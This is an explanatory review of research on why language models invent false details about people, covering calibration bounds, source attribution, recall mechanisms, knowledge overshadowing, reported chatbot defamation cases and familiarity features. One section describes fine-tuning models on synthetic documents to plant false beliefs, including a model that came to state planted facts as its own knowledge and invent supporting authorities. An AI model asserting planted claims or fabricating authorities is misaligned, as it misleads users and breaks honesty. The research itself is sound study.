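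A model may still partly store a fact that it can no longer recall. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on facts one after another, then identified those it could no longer give in answer to any test question. For facts trained by repeating the same statement, the model kept about 69% of the original gain in that statement's log-probability. Across 54 failed cases, 68.8% of the answers gave the newest fact instead. These failures look more like trouble connecting a question with the right memory than loss of the memory itself.

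### Facts that appear only once

Zucchet's model was overconfident about strangers, but even a base model with well-judged confidence will get many facts about people wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave a statistical argument for this, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover users' questions and "I don't know" answers from the model.

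The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a fixed set independently of all the others. The training text contains no errors: it either gives the correct answer, always in the same form, or says "I don't know". Users ask each question as often as it comes up in training. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

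$$\text{err} \ge s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question is $m$, which is 364 for birthdays in a 365-day year. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model gives answers it assigns a probability above $1/m$ and how often those answers occur in the text it is learning from. Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if the two rates differed, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

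Suppose one in five training examples gives the birthday of somebody whose birthday appears nowhere else.

| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Birthdays that appear exactly once | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Seen-once share, $s$ | 20% | 20% |
| Subtract $2/364$ | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Subtract the term for limited data | 11.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Minimum error rate if $\delta=0$ | 7.7% | 18.0% |

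*Worked example of the bound of Kalai and colleagues.*

Kalai and colleagues use the same 20% in their informal version of the bound, where they expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The table shows that this is a fair approximation for a very large body of text but too strong for a smaller one. They also prove that some well-calibrated method has an error rate barely above $s$, so the bound is close to the best possible.

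The number of people whose birthdays appear only once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further examples will probably concern somebody new. The model won't necessarily get the birthdays that appear once wrong, but it has no information about the missing ones. A well-calibrated base model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as that answer appears in its training text. Otherwise it produces a date, which for the missing birthdays is wrong 364 times out of 365.

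Kalai and colleagues derive their results by comparing a model's errors in writing statements with its errors in judging whether statements are true. Any model can serve as a true-or-false classifier if we count a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. For the birthday of someone who wasn't in the training data, any classifier will be wrong at least about half the time, so the model will be wrong almost every time it writes one.

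The bound applies to base models. It would not hold for a model that answered "I don't know" to everything, or for one that looked up known answers and declined to answer the rest. Fine-tuning could move a chatbot toward this behavior, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rules discourage it. Real biographies also don't meet the bound's conditions. A Norwegian name makes some home towns more likely than others, which helps a model guess, while errors in the training text lead to more mistakes.

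This argument does not depend on the model confusing its sources. The bound holds even if every training document is true, and the errors concern people about whom the model has no memory to misattribute. The argument therefore supports the simpler explanation for a private citizen like Holmen, that the model filled a gap. Kalai's birthday is an example. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for it three times and told to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Because the three answers differ, they look more like fresh guesses than a stored false fact.

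### Training a model to name its sources

When a model has a fact, training can preserve some information about its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and taught a model to cite it. They built 100,000 documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and made the identifiers from parts of the people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pre-training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents. They then used half of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions with citations, and tested it on the other half.

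The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those answers. It therefore gave both a correct answer and the correct source for about 42% of all questions. The software allowed only identifiers of real training documents, so the model could cite the wrong document but could not invent one.

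Khalifa and colleagues suspect that an identifier at the end of a document teaches the model which label belongs to the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact. They could use just one identifier per document by training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. They also had to stop the model from looking across documents packed together for training, because it otherwise linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents.

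In the same study, copying a fact into several different documents improved the model's answers but not its citations, while shuffling the sentences within a document improved both. This also fits the idea that variation detaches facts from sources. The success rate could be lower on real text, because facts about real people are usually scattered over many pages, whereas each fact in the main experiment belonged to only one document.

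In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real text, including Wikipedia and ordinary web pages, and to models of 3 and 7 billion weights. Their method trained the link between facts and identifiers more actively, and raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over a simpler method. Performance was still improving when they had expanded the training text to 16 times its original length, so better provenance apparently takes much more training.

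A coarser label is easier to learn, as the calculation in bits would suggest. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on five collections of data and taught them to print a tag for the relevant collection whenever a special token opened the prompt. The models chose the right tag about 96% of the time. But a separate, smaller classifier reached about 98% without access to what the models had stored, so much of the task may be recognising a topic or style. Mo and colleagues reply that their models still traced answers well when the answer was a single letter, while the outside methods failed, but the models could still have identified the collection from the question.

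Developers can also search for the source from outside the model. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles. Their best method placed the supporting article among its first ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the strongest standard search. The method requires a collection of candidate documents, which people outside the company usually don't have.

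### Web addresses in the training text

Some developers already add source information, though their aim is to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes starting each document with its web domain for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents, so that the model also works without the label. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Broad topic labels and quality scores gave no noticeable gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later reported that other labels can help if they are detailed enough, and that putting metadata after a document can also speed up training.

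A model that learns faster does not necessarily remember its sources. A label $s$ in front of a text $x$ trains the model to estimate $P(x\mid s)$, the probability of the words given the source. Citing a source requires the reverse, $P(s\mid x)$, and for a single fact instead of a whole page. Khalifa's poor results with an identifier at the start suggest that learning to estimate $P(x\mid s)$ does not automatically teach a model to estimate $P(s\mid x)$.

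The method may also help least when a chatbot user asks a short question, such as "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on artificial languages and found that it improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones. These results may not carry over to English.

### Documents that come with a warning

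The label that would matter most for a person's reputation is a warning that a claim is false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true. The false claims ranged from absurd ones, such as a new law of gravity, to plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The researchers counted a model as believing a claim if it answered and reasoned as though the claim were true.

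They then put a warning at the top of every document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both versions weakened belief in the absurd claims but made little or no difference to belief in the plausible ones. When models were shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, they easily spotted the warning. Because they could read the warning in the document, this doesn't tell us whether any trace of it remained in the weights.

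A different kind of label worked. The researchers replaced the documents with sample conversations, each opening with a list of the false facts, labelled as false, and an instruction to pretend they were true. After this training, the model did not treat the claims as true when the instruction was absent. The same approach was only partly effective in documents. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. The model may also have had less need to store the false facts because they were already in the instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, since the longer warning also summarised the false facts and had little effect.

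Models can also absorb the content of fiction. In *FictionalQA* (2025), training on fictional documents made models better at predicting the answers to questions about those documents. This result does not show whether the models also learned that the documents were fictional.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested something close to reality monitoring. They gave models the name of a person, place or thing, asked whether it was real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for 24 real names and 24 fictional ones. Models trained on many documents about one false fact became worse at separating real things from newly invented ones. Another model, trained on documents about thousands of false facts, each stated in a marked field before the document, kept most of this ability. The marked field may have helped, but this model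 also saw far fewer documents per fact, along with some true facts and ordinary conversations.

The original model nearly always mentioned the source when it went along with a false fact in the marked field. After this second kind of training, the model often stated the fact as its own knowledge, and in some answers made up authorities to support it. Sutradhar and Roger wanted this result, and added another round of training that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source.

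## How true and false details are joined in one answer

A model writes out what it has stored about a person one token at a time. Researchers have traced this process most closely for short prompts with one correct continuation, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Their findings suggest that a model uses many of the same mechanisms to recall a fact and to produce a plausible guess, which would explain why recalled facts and guesses can appear in the same sentence.

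### Recalling a single fact

At every layer, a model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward layers transform each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

$$x_i^{\ell}=x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+m_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads add, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. The final vector of the last token determines which word comes next.

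*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each and found that they recall a fact in three steps. In the first, early layers add associations to the vector for the last piece of the subject's name, the only piece whose vector can draw on the whole name. GPT-2, for example, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and adds the associations to the vector for "nea". Translated back into words, the vector for the American football player Joe Montana gave "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", among others. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for such vectors came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%.

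In the second step, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token. In the third step, attention heads at the last token extract the matching attribute from the name's vector. Blocking those heads' access to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. The correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector before the heads moved it to first place, so they do more than copy the most prominent association.

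Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their study does not show where recall goes wrong. The roles of feed-forward layers and attention in recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen models rely more on attention.

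### Adding up partial answers

Because every component adds to the same vector, researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the score of a possible next word. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) did this in *Summing Up The Facts*, mainly for the model Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads respond to the subject. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball", even though the prompt asks for a country. Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many countries or many sports, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers at the last token also raise the scores of words of the right type. The correct answer usually scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

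The table shows how this could work for "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", using invented scores and only four possible words. The model turns each total score $z$ into a probability proportional to $e^z$.

| Next word | Score from the relation | Score from the name | Probability with both | Probability from the relation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 2 | 3 | 76% | 21% |
| football | 3 | 0 | 10% | 56% |
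| tennis | 2 | 0 | 4% | 21% |
| NBA | 0 | 3 | 10% | 3% |

*Invented scores, to illustrate how contributions add up. Probabilities are rounded.*

The last column applies when the model has nothing stored about the person. The relation still limits the answer to sports, and the most typical sport becomes the most likely one. The probabilities are flatter than before, which may be a warning sign, but the software still picks a word, and "football" reads as smoothly as a recalled fact.

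Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of prompts and kept only those where the correct answer was among the model's top ten, so the missing-attribute case is an extrapolation from their results. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers directly and distinguished two kinds of error. In the first, the name's vector held too little information about the correct answer. In the second, the correct answer was available, meaning that it ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at some layer, but later attention heads failed to select it.

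By this measure, failures of selection made up 77.9% of errors in Llama-2 and 69.8% in Pythia, but only 32.7% in GPT-J. The threshold is generous: it admits 320 words in Llama-2, so a common answer, such as a large country, might qualify by default. But the two groups of errors also differed in other ways. For example, adding random noise to the name was much more likely to tip the model towards the correct answer when selection had failed. A failure of selection is closer to a source-monitoring error, because the model has the right information but uses something else. In the other group, the name's vector holds too little information and the model fills the gap.

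### An invented biography

Suppose a model's training text contains an article describing Ada Fjordwick, a made-up person, as a journalist from Bergen. It also contains many reports of fraud trials under her byline, but nothing about her education. A better-known novelist, also made up, is called Ingrid Fjordwick. Asked about Ada, the model writes:

*Ada Fjordwick is a journalist from Bergen. She studied at the University of Oslo and has written several crime novels. In 2015 a court convicted her of fraud, and she spent two years in prison.*

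The early layers combine the pieces of Ada's name and add associations such as "journalist", "Bergen", "court" and "fraud". After "is a", attention heads extract "journalist", which is true. After "studied at the University of", they extract nothing about her, but the relation makes a university name likely, and Oslo is a typical one for a Norwegian journalist. The novels are by Ingrid, whose surname is linked to fiction much more often than to court reporting. "Court" and "fraud" are linked to Ada's name because she reported on the trial, but she was not the defendant. Once the answer includes a conviction, a prison term is a likely continuation.

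This only illustrates how the steps could combine. Nobody has traced all four errors in a single biography, and the evidence for each comes from separate experiments, few of which involve life stories.

### Typical values

Many details in a biography are easy to guess from the rest of it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, investigated why models guess some kinds of detail more readily than others. They suspected that it depends on whether a single formula links subjects to their attributes. For a given relation, such as the country a landmark is in, they fitted a formula of the form

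$$\hat{o}=Ws+b,$$

where $s$ is the model's vector for a subject, $\hat{o}$ is the predicted vector for the answer, and $W$ and $b$ are the same for every subject. They scored the relation by how much closer in direction $\hat{o}$ was to the correct answer than $s$ had been, using examples they had left out of the fitting. A high score means that the relation is close to linear. A landmark's country scored 0.94 and a company's chief executive 0.62.

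If a formula works for nearly every subject, it will also produce a plausible answer for a subject that does not exist. Lu and colleagues tested this by asking four chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. They counted any definite answer as an error. Asked which country the non-existent "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered "United States". The more linear a relation was, the more often the models answered instead of refusing, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation was 0.90 for a model with 24 billion weights and 0.58 for one with 123 billion.

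When models answered wrongly about real subjects, their answers were also more likely to be of the right type, such as a real country, if the relation was more linear (correlations from 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, models more often made up a name. For example, one model said that the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was "Salomon Menuhin", a name that no publicly known person has.

Each correlation is based on only 15 relations, and Lu and colleagues say they have not shown that linearity causes the errors. Countries are also easy to guess, whatever the formula, because there are a limited number of them. Linearity still predicted errors after the researchers allowed for how concentrated the answers were, but they could not fully separate the two explanations. They had also told the models to answer in a single short phrase, which may have discouraged refusals. Whether a model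 answers at all also depends on whether it recognizes the name as familiar.

### Better-known facts that displace rarer ones

A model may also have learned the right fact but produce a more common one instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. They asked OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. It named Fei-Fei Li, but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In the training data, the male combination appeared 431 times and the female one never appeared. The example shows how a common pattern can influence an answer, but it is weak evidence that one stored fact displaced another, because the model had no recorded mentions of the requested combination to learn from.

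The researchers' fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, because the models had training examples of both the common and the rare answer. In one test, they trained models on invented events with invented dates, making some dates much more frequent than others. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to a question that called for the rare one, and divided this by how often it gave the common answer when that was correct. When the ratio of common to rare examples increased from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1, the result rose from 45.7% to 70.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 16.5% to 26.3% for the much smaller Pythia-410m.

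Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They found that the error rate $R$ followed

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $P$ is the ratio of common to rare examples, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Errors also increased with model size, and when the wording that two statements share was long compared with the part that tells them apart. Two journalists with the same surname and home town could be especially easy to confuse, since only a first name separates them. But real people differ in many more ways than random sequences do, so the formula can't tell us how often this happens in biographies.

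In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether models mix people up because they favour famous names. Each question gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between them without web search. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so DeepSeek's result is closer to chance than to perfect accuracy. Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

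Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. In all eight model settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple bias towards famous people would produce. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, for example, was wrong 8.20% of the time in those cases and 13.52% in the others. A likely reason is that models store more about famous people, which makes them easier to rule out. This result doesn't contradict the overshadowing experiments, which varied how often a statement appeared and not how famous its subject was. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from strong links between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

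The study also included separate questions about the two facts needed to choose between each pair of scientists. With low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Such cases made up about 61% of its errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and in the worst setting they were wrong 3.38% of the time. So the models could compare two people when given the facts. Like Jacoby's students listening for digits, they sometimes failed to use information they could produce under other conditions.

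### People on the wrong side of an event

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who spent years reporting on court cases around Tübingen. In August 2024, the broadcaster SWR reported that when he looked himself up in Microsoft's Copilot, the chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser and an escapee from a psychiatric hospital. He had covered cases like these. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number.

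Reuters reported in April 2023 that ChatGPT had generated false claims that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, was a guilty party in a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank and had gone to prison. Hood did work for the subsidiary, but he told the authorities about the bribes, and nobody ever charged him. ChatGPT's account combined a real scandal and Hood's real connection to it with a false description of his role.

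The first step of recall may explain this. The associations that Geva and colleagues found in a name's vector look like a loose collection of related words. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 produced "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The collection for Bernklau might contain "court", "abuse" and "convicted" without indicating that he was the reporter. If a prompt then asks what he is known for, those words are already more likely to appear in the answer, and far more texts say that someone was convicted of a crime than that someone wrote about one.

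Research on the "reversal curse" gives this idea some indirect support. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues suggest this is because the route they found runs only from a subject to its attributes, and *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) also traces the problem to associations that models learn in one direction. An article that opens with Bernklau's byline and then describes a crime would therefore train a model to produce words about crime after his name, whatever his role was.

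We can't be certain that either error came from what the model had stored. Copilot searches the web, so it may have retrieved Bernklau's articles and misread them. A direct test could train models on text about invented people, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and give each person the role of reporter, witness or defendant. If the explanation is right, models should confuse the roles more often when names and crimes appear close together.

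### Building on an earlier mistake

A model chooses each new token based on all the text so far, including its own mistakes, so one error can lead to others. Researchers call this snowballing. It may be how the false claim that Holmen committed murder led to the claim that he received a 21-year sentence. One experiment found that models support an early wrong answer with further claims that they label false when those claims are presented separately. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) later set out to extend that experiment in *From Architecture to Output*.

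If errors build up, later parts of a biography should contain more of them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a generated biography into short claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Scores were lower for people who are rarely written about, and claims near the end of a biography were more often wrong than those near the start.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives newer figures based on biographies of 64 people, with each claim checked on the web by a Claude model. It does not break the figures down by how well known the people are.

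| Model | Claims supported overall | Errors at the start | Relative rise by the end | Errors at the end (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.7% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2% | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 10.4% | 174.2% | 29% |

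*Accuracy of generated biographies, from Chakrabarti. The last column is the starting error rate increased by the relative rise, so 13.8% with a rise of 229.6% becomes about 45%.*

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their errors rise faster over the course of an answer, but this depends on measuring the rise relative to the starting error rate. A model that starts with 97% errors can barely get worse, while one that starts with 14% can double or triple its rate. In the Qwen3 models from 4B upwards, the error rate rises by about 20 to 32 percentage points, with no steady trend as size increases. The larger models still make fewer errors at the end of an answer than the smallest ones do at the start.

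Biographies tend to open with a person's nationality and occupation and move on to dates, awards and other details that are harder to get right, so more errors near the end don't prove that one mistake leads to another. Chakrabarti therefore also compared what followed true and false claims in answers to a different set of open-ended questions. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. This ratio rose with model size, to 1.71 for the 8B model. It stayed above 1 in answers that contained both true and false claims, so the effect is not only due to some topics being harder than others. But it could still arise because difficult details sit next to each other within a single answer.

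An intervention by Chakrabarti gives stronger evidence that what happens after the first error matters. After a model's first false claim, Chakrabarti used a larger model's probabilities to reduce the chance of words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer, though some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's better knowledge.

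Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which a chat model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact lowered that share by about as much.

When asked the same questions afresh, the models gave the correct answer only twice in 111 attempts, so they were not suppressing a truth they had stored in order to stay consistent. Any replacement may interrupt the story that the original mistake started. Some of the later errors may also have been separate inventions that were less likely to follow the new wording. Most of the answers came from one small model, and the questions were about obscure facts, so the results might differ for facts that a model can recall.

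## How a model registers that a name is familiar

A model with nothing stored about a person can still fill in a typical sport, university or prison term. Many chat assistants decline to answer about some names but not others. To be selective, a model must internally represent names that were common in its training text differently from names that were not. Researchers have found such differences in several models. Changing them can make a model refuse a question about a star athlete or write a biography of somebody who doesn't exist.

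### Separating activations into features

The activation vector for the last piece of a name combines many kinds of information. For "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", it might include basketball, Chicago and the fact that a name has just ended, all in the same list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to pull these apart. It approximates the vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

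$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents or features. The autoencoder learns them by minimising

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|a(x)\|_0,$$

where $\|a(x)\|_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. The first term makes the approximation accurate, and the second makes it use few features. A threshold sets weak activations to exactly zero, so nearly all features are off for any given token. Researchers then read texts in which a feature is active and work out what it seems to represent.

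Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should find. *Position* (2025) argues that this makes the method good at finding concepts nobody had thought of, even though simpler methods have done better when researchers can specify the concept in advance.

### Known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and repeated the main steps on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the database Wikidata, along with facts such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They had each model complete sentences about these facts. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

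The labels therefore describe what one model can complete, not how famous a person is. They are also rough, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name, and it may have stored facts about a player other than the three tested.

For each feature, the researchers measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and on the last token of unknown ones. The difference is the feature's separation score:

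$$s_j^{\text{known}}=f_j^{\text{known}}-f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of names on which feature $j$ is active. A feature that was active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. To find features that respond to unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature had to score well for players, films, cities and songs to rank high. A high score for players alone might only mean that the feature responds to well-known basketball teams. The researchers also discarded any feature that was active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

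In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the top two features, reports that they are in layers 13 and 15. This timing fits the steps of recall that Geva and colleagues found in older models. By the middle layers, a model has already added any associations it has with a name to the name's last token, so it can register whether there were any.

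The unknown-entity feature was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the film title "20 Angry Men", the song "Turquoise Submarine" and even the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models were trained. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in the 9B version, and 76% and 13% in Llama. The features respond to something about novelty, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity feature missed almost half of the new songs. Some of the titles may also have appeared in the training text for other reasons.

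The features might instead respond to surprising tokens, since the pieces of an unfamiliar name are hard to predict whatever the model has stored about the person. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on general web text and found correlations of less than 0.07 between the features' activity and the probability of the token. However, the unknown-entity feature tended to be active on somewhat less predictable tokens, so surprise may account for part of the signal.

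### Steering towards refusal or invention

If a feature affects whether a model answers, changing the feature should change the behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d_j.$$

They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions about unknown entities. Google had fine-tuned this version partly on examples of declining to answer, and it already refused some of the questions without steering. When they added the unknown-entity feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, the model refused almost all of the questions, for every type of entity. With the direction added, it also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player.

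Turning up the known-entity feature had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about the non-existent Wilson Brown, while the steered model made up an answer.

The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the effect of adding the direction, because it removes something the model was already computing. But it removes the direction from all text, not only from names, so other changes could have contributed to the drop in refusals.

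The researchers steered strongly, with values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the activation vector. The results can be uneven, as in their example of Leo Barnhorst, one of the basketball players in the data. Without steering, the model answered that he was born in Berlin. At 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to such details, and at 400 that it could find no player of that name. At 500, still within the chosen range, it described him as a professional soccer player. Above 600 the replies began to break down into fragments.

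The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. In Llama, turning up the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

The autoencoders had learned their features from base models, but the same directions also changed how often the chat models refused. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a distinction already present in the base models. This would fit Zucchet and colleagues' experiments on invented people, in which a small model was less confident about names absent from its training data, even without any fine-tuning on refusals.

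### Less attention to an unfamiliar name

The familiarity signal also affects how much a model retrieves about a person. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found attention heads that extract attributes from a name, similar to those Geva and colleagues had described. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two such heads, in layers 18 and 20, raised the scores of words like "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

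These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers turned up the unknown-entity feature, the heads attended less even to a known name, and when they turned up the known-entity feature, the heads attended more to an unknown one.

To check that these changes in attention didn't come merely from disturbing the model, they compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma model and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in the larger Gemma model. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity feature produced the effect instead.

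If the familiarity signal is too weak, a model may fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. A signal that is too strong could trigger the attention heads that extract attributes even when the model has stored few about that person, and the model must still produce a next word.

The signal has much less influence when somebody asks the model directly whether it knows a name. The researchers asked Gemma to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the two features moved the answers in the expected directions, though only slightly for unknown entities. So when a chatbot says it has heard of somebody, its answer is a poor guide to the familiarity signal inside it.

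### A separate signal of uncertainty

Recognising a name is different from having the answer to a particular question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for features whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. They used the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, and left out questions that it refused. For each feature, they took the difference between its average activation before correct and wrong answers, and divided it by its standard error. As before, they preferred features that worked for every type of entity.

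The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, so it carries information about correctness but would miss many errors or raise many false alarms. In ordinary text, it was active in sentences about things that nobody has disclosed or found out, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Apparently the model has a general representation of missing information that is also somewhat active when its own answer is about to be wrong.

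The researchers calculated the figure from films, cities and songs. They left out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them, so the result does not cover people.

### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ferrando's experiments show that familiarity features can change refusals, but they don't show the steps in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment, replace the neurons in the feed-forward layers. They could then graph which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a single prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude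 and tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar to Claude, yet when it had to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote that he played pickleball. But when a user asked in a chat which sport he played, Claude apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of him. Fine-tuning had evidently added something that suppressed the guess.

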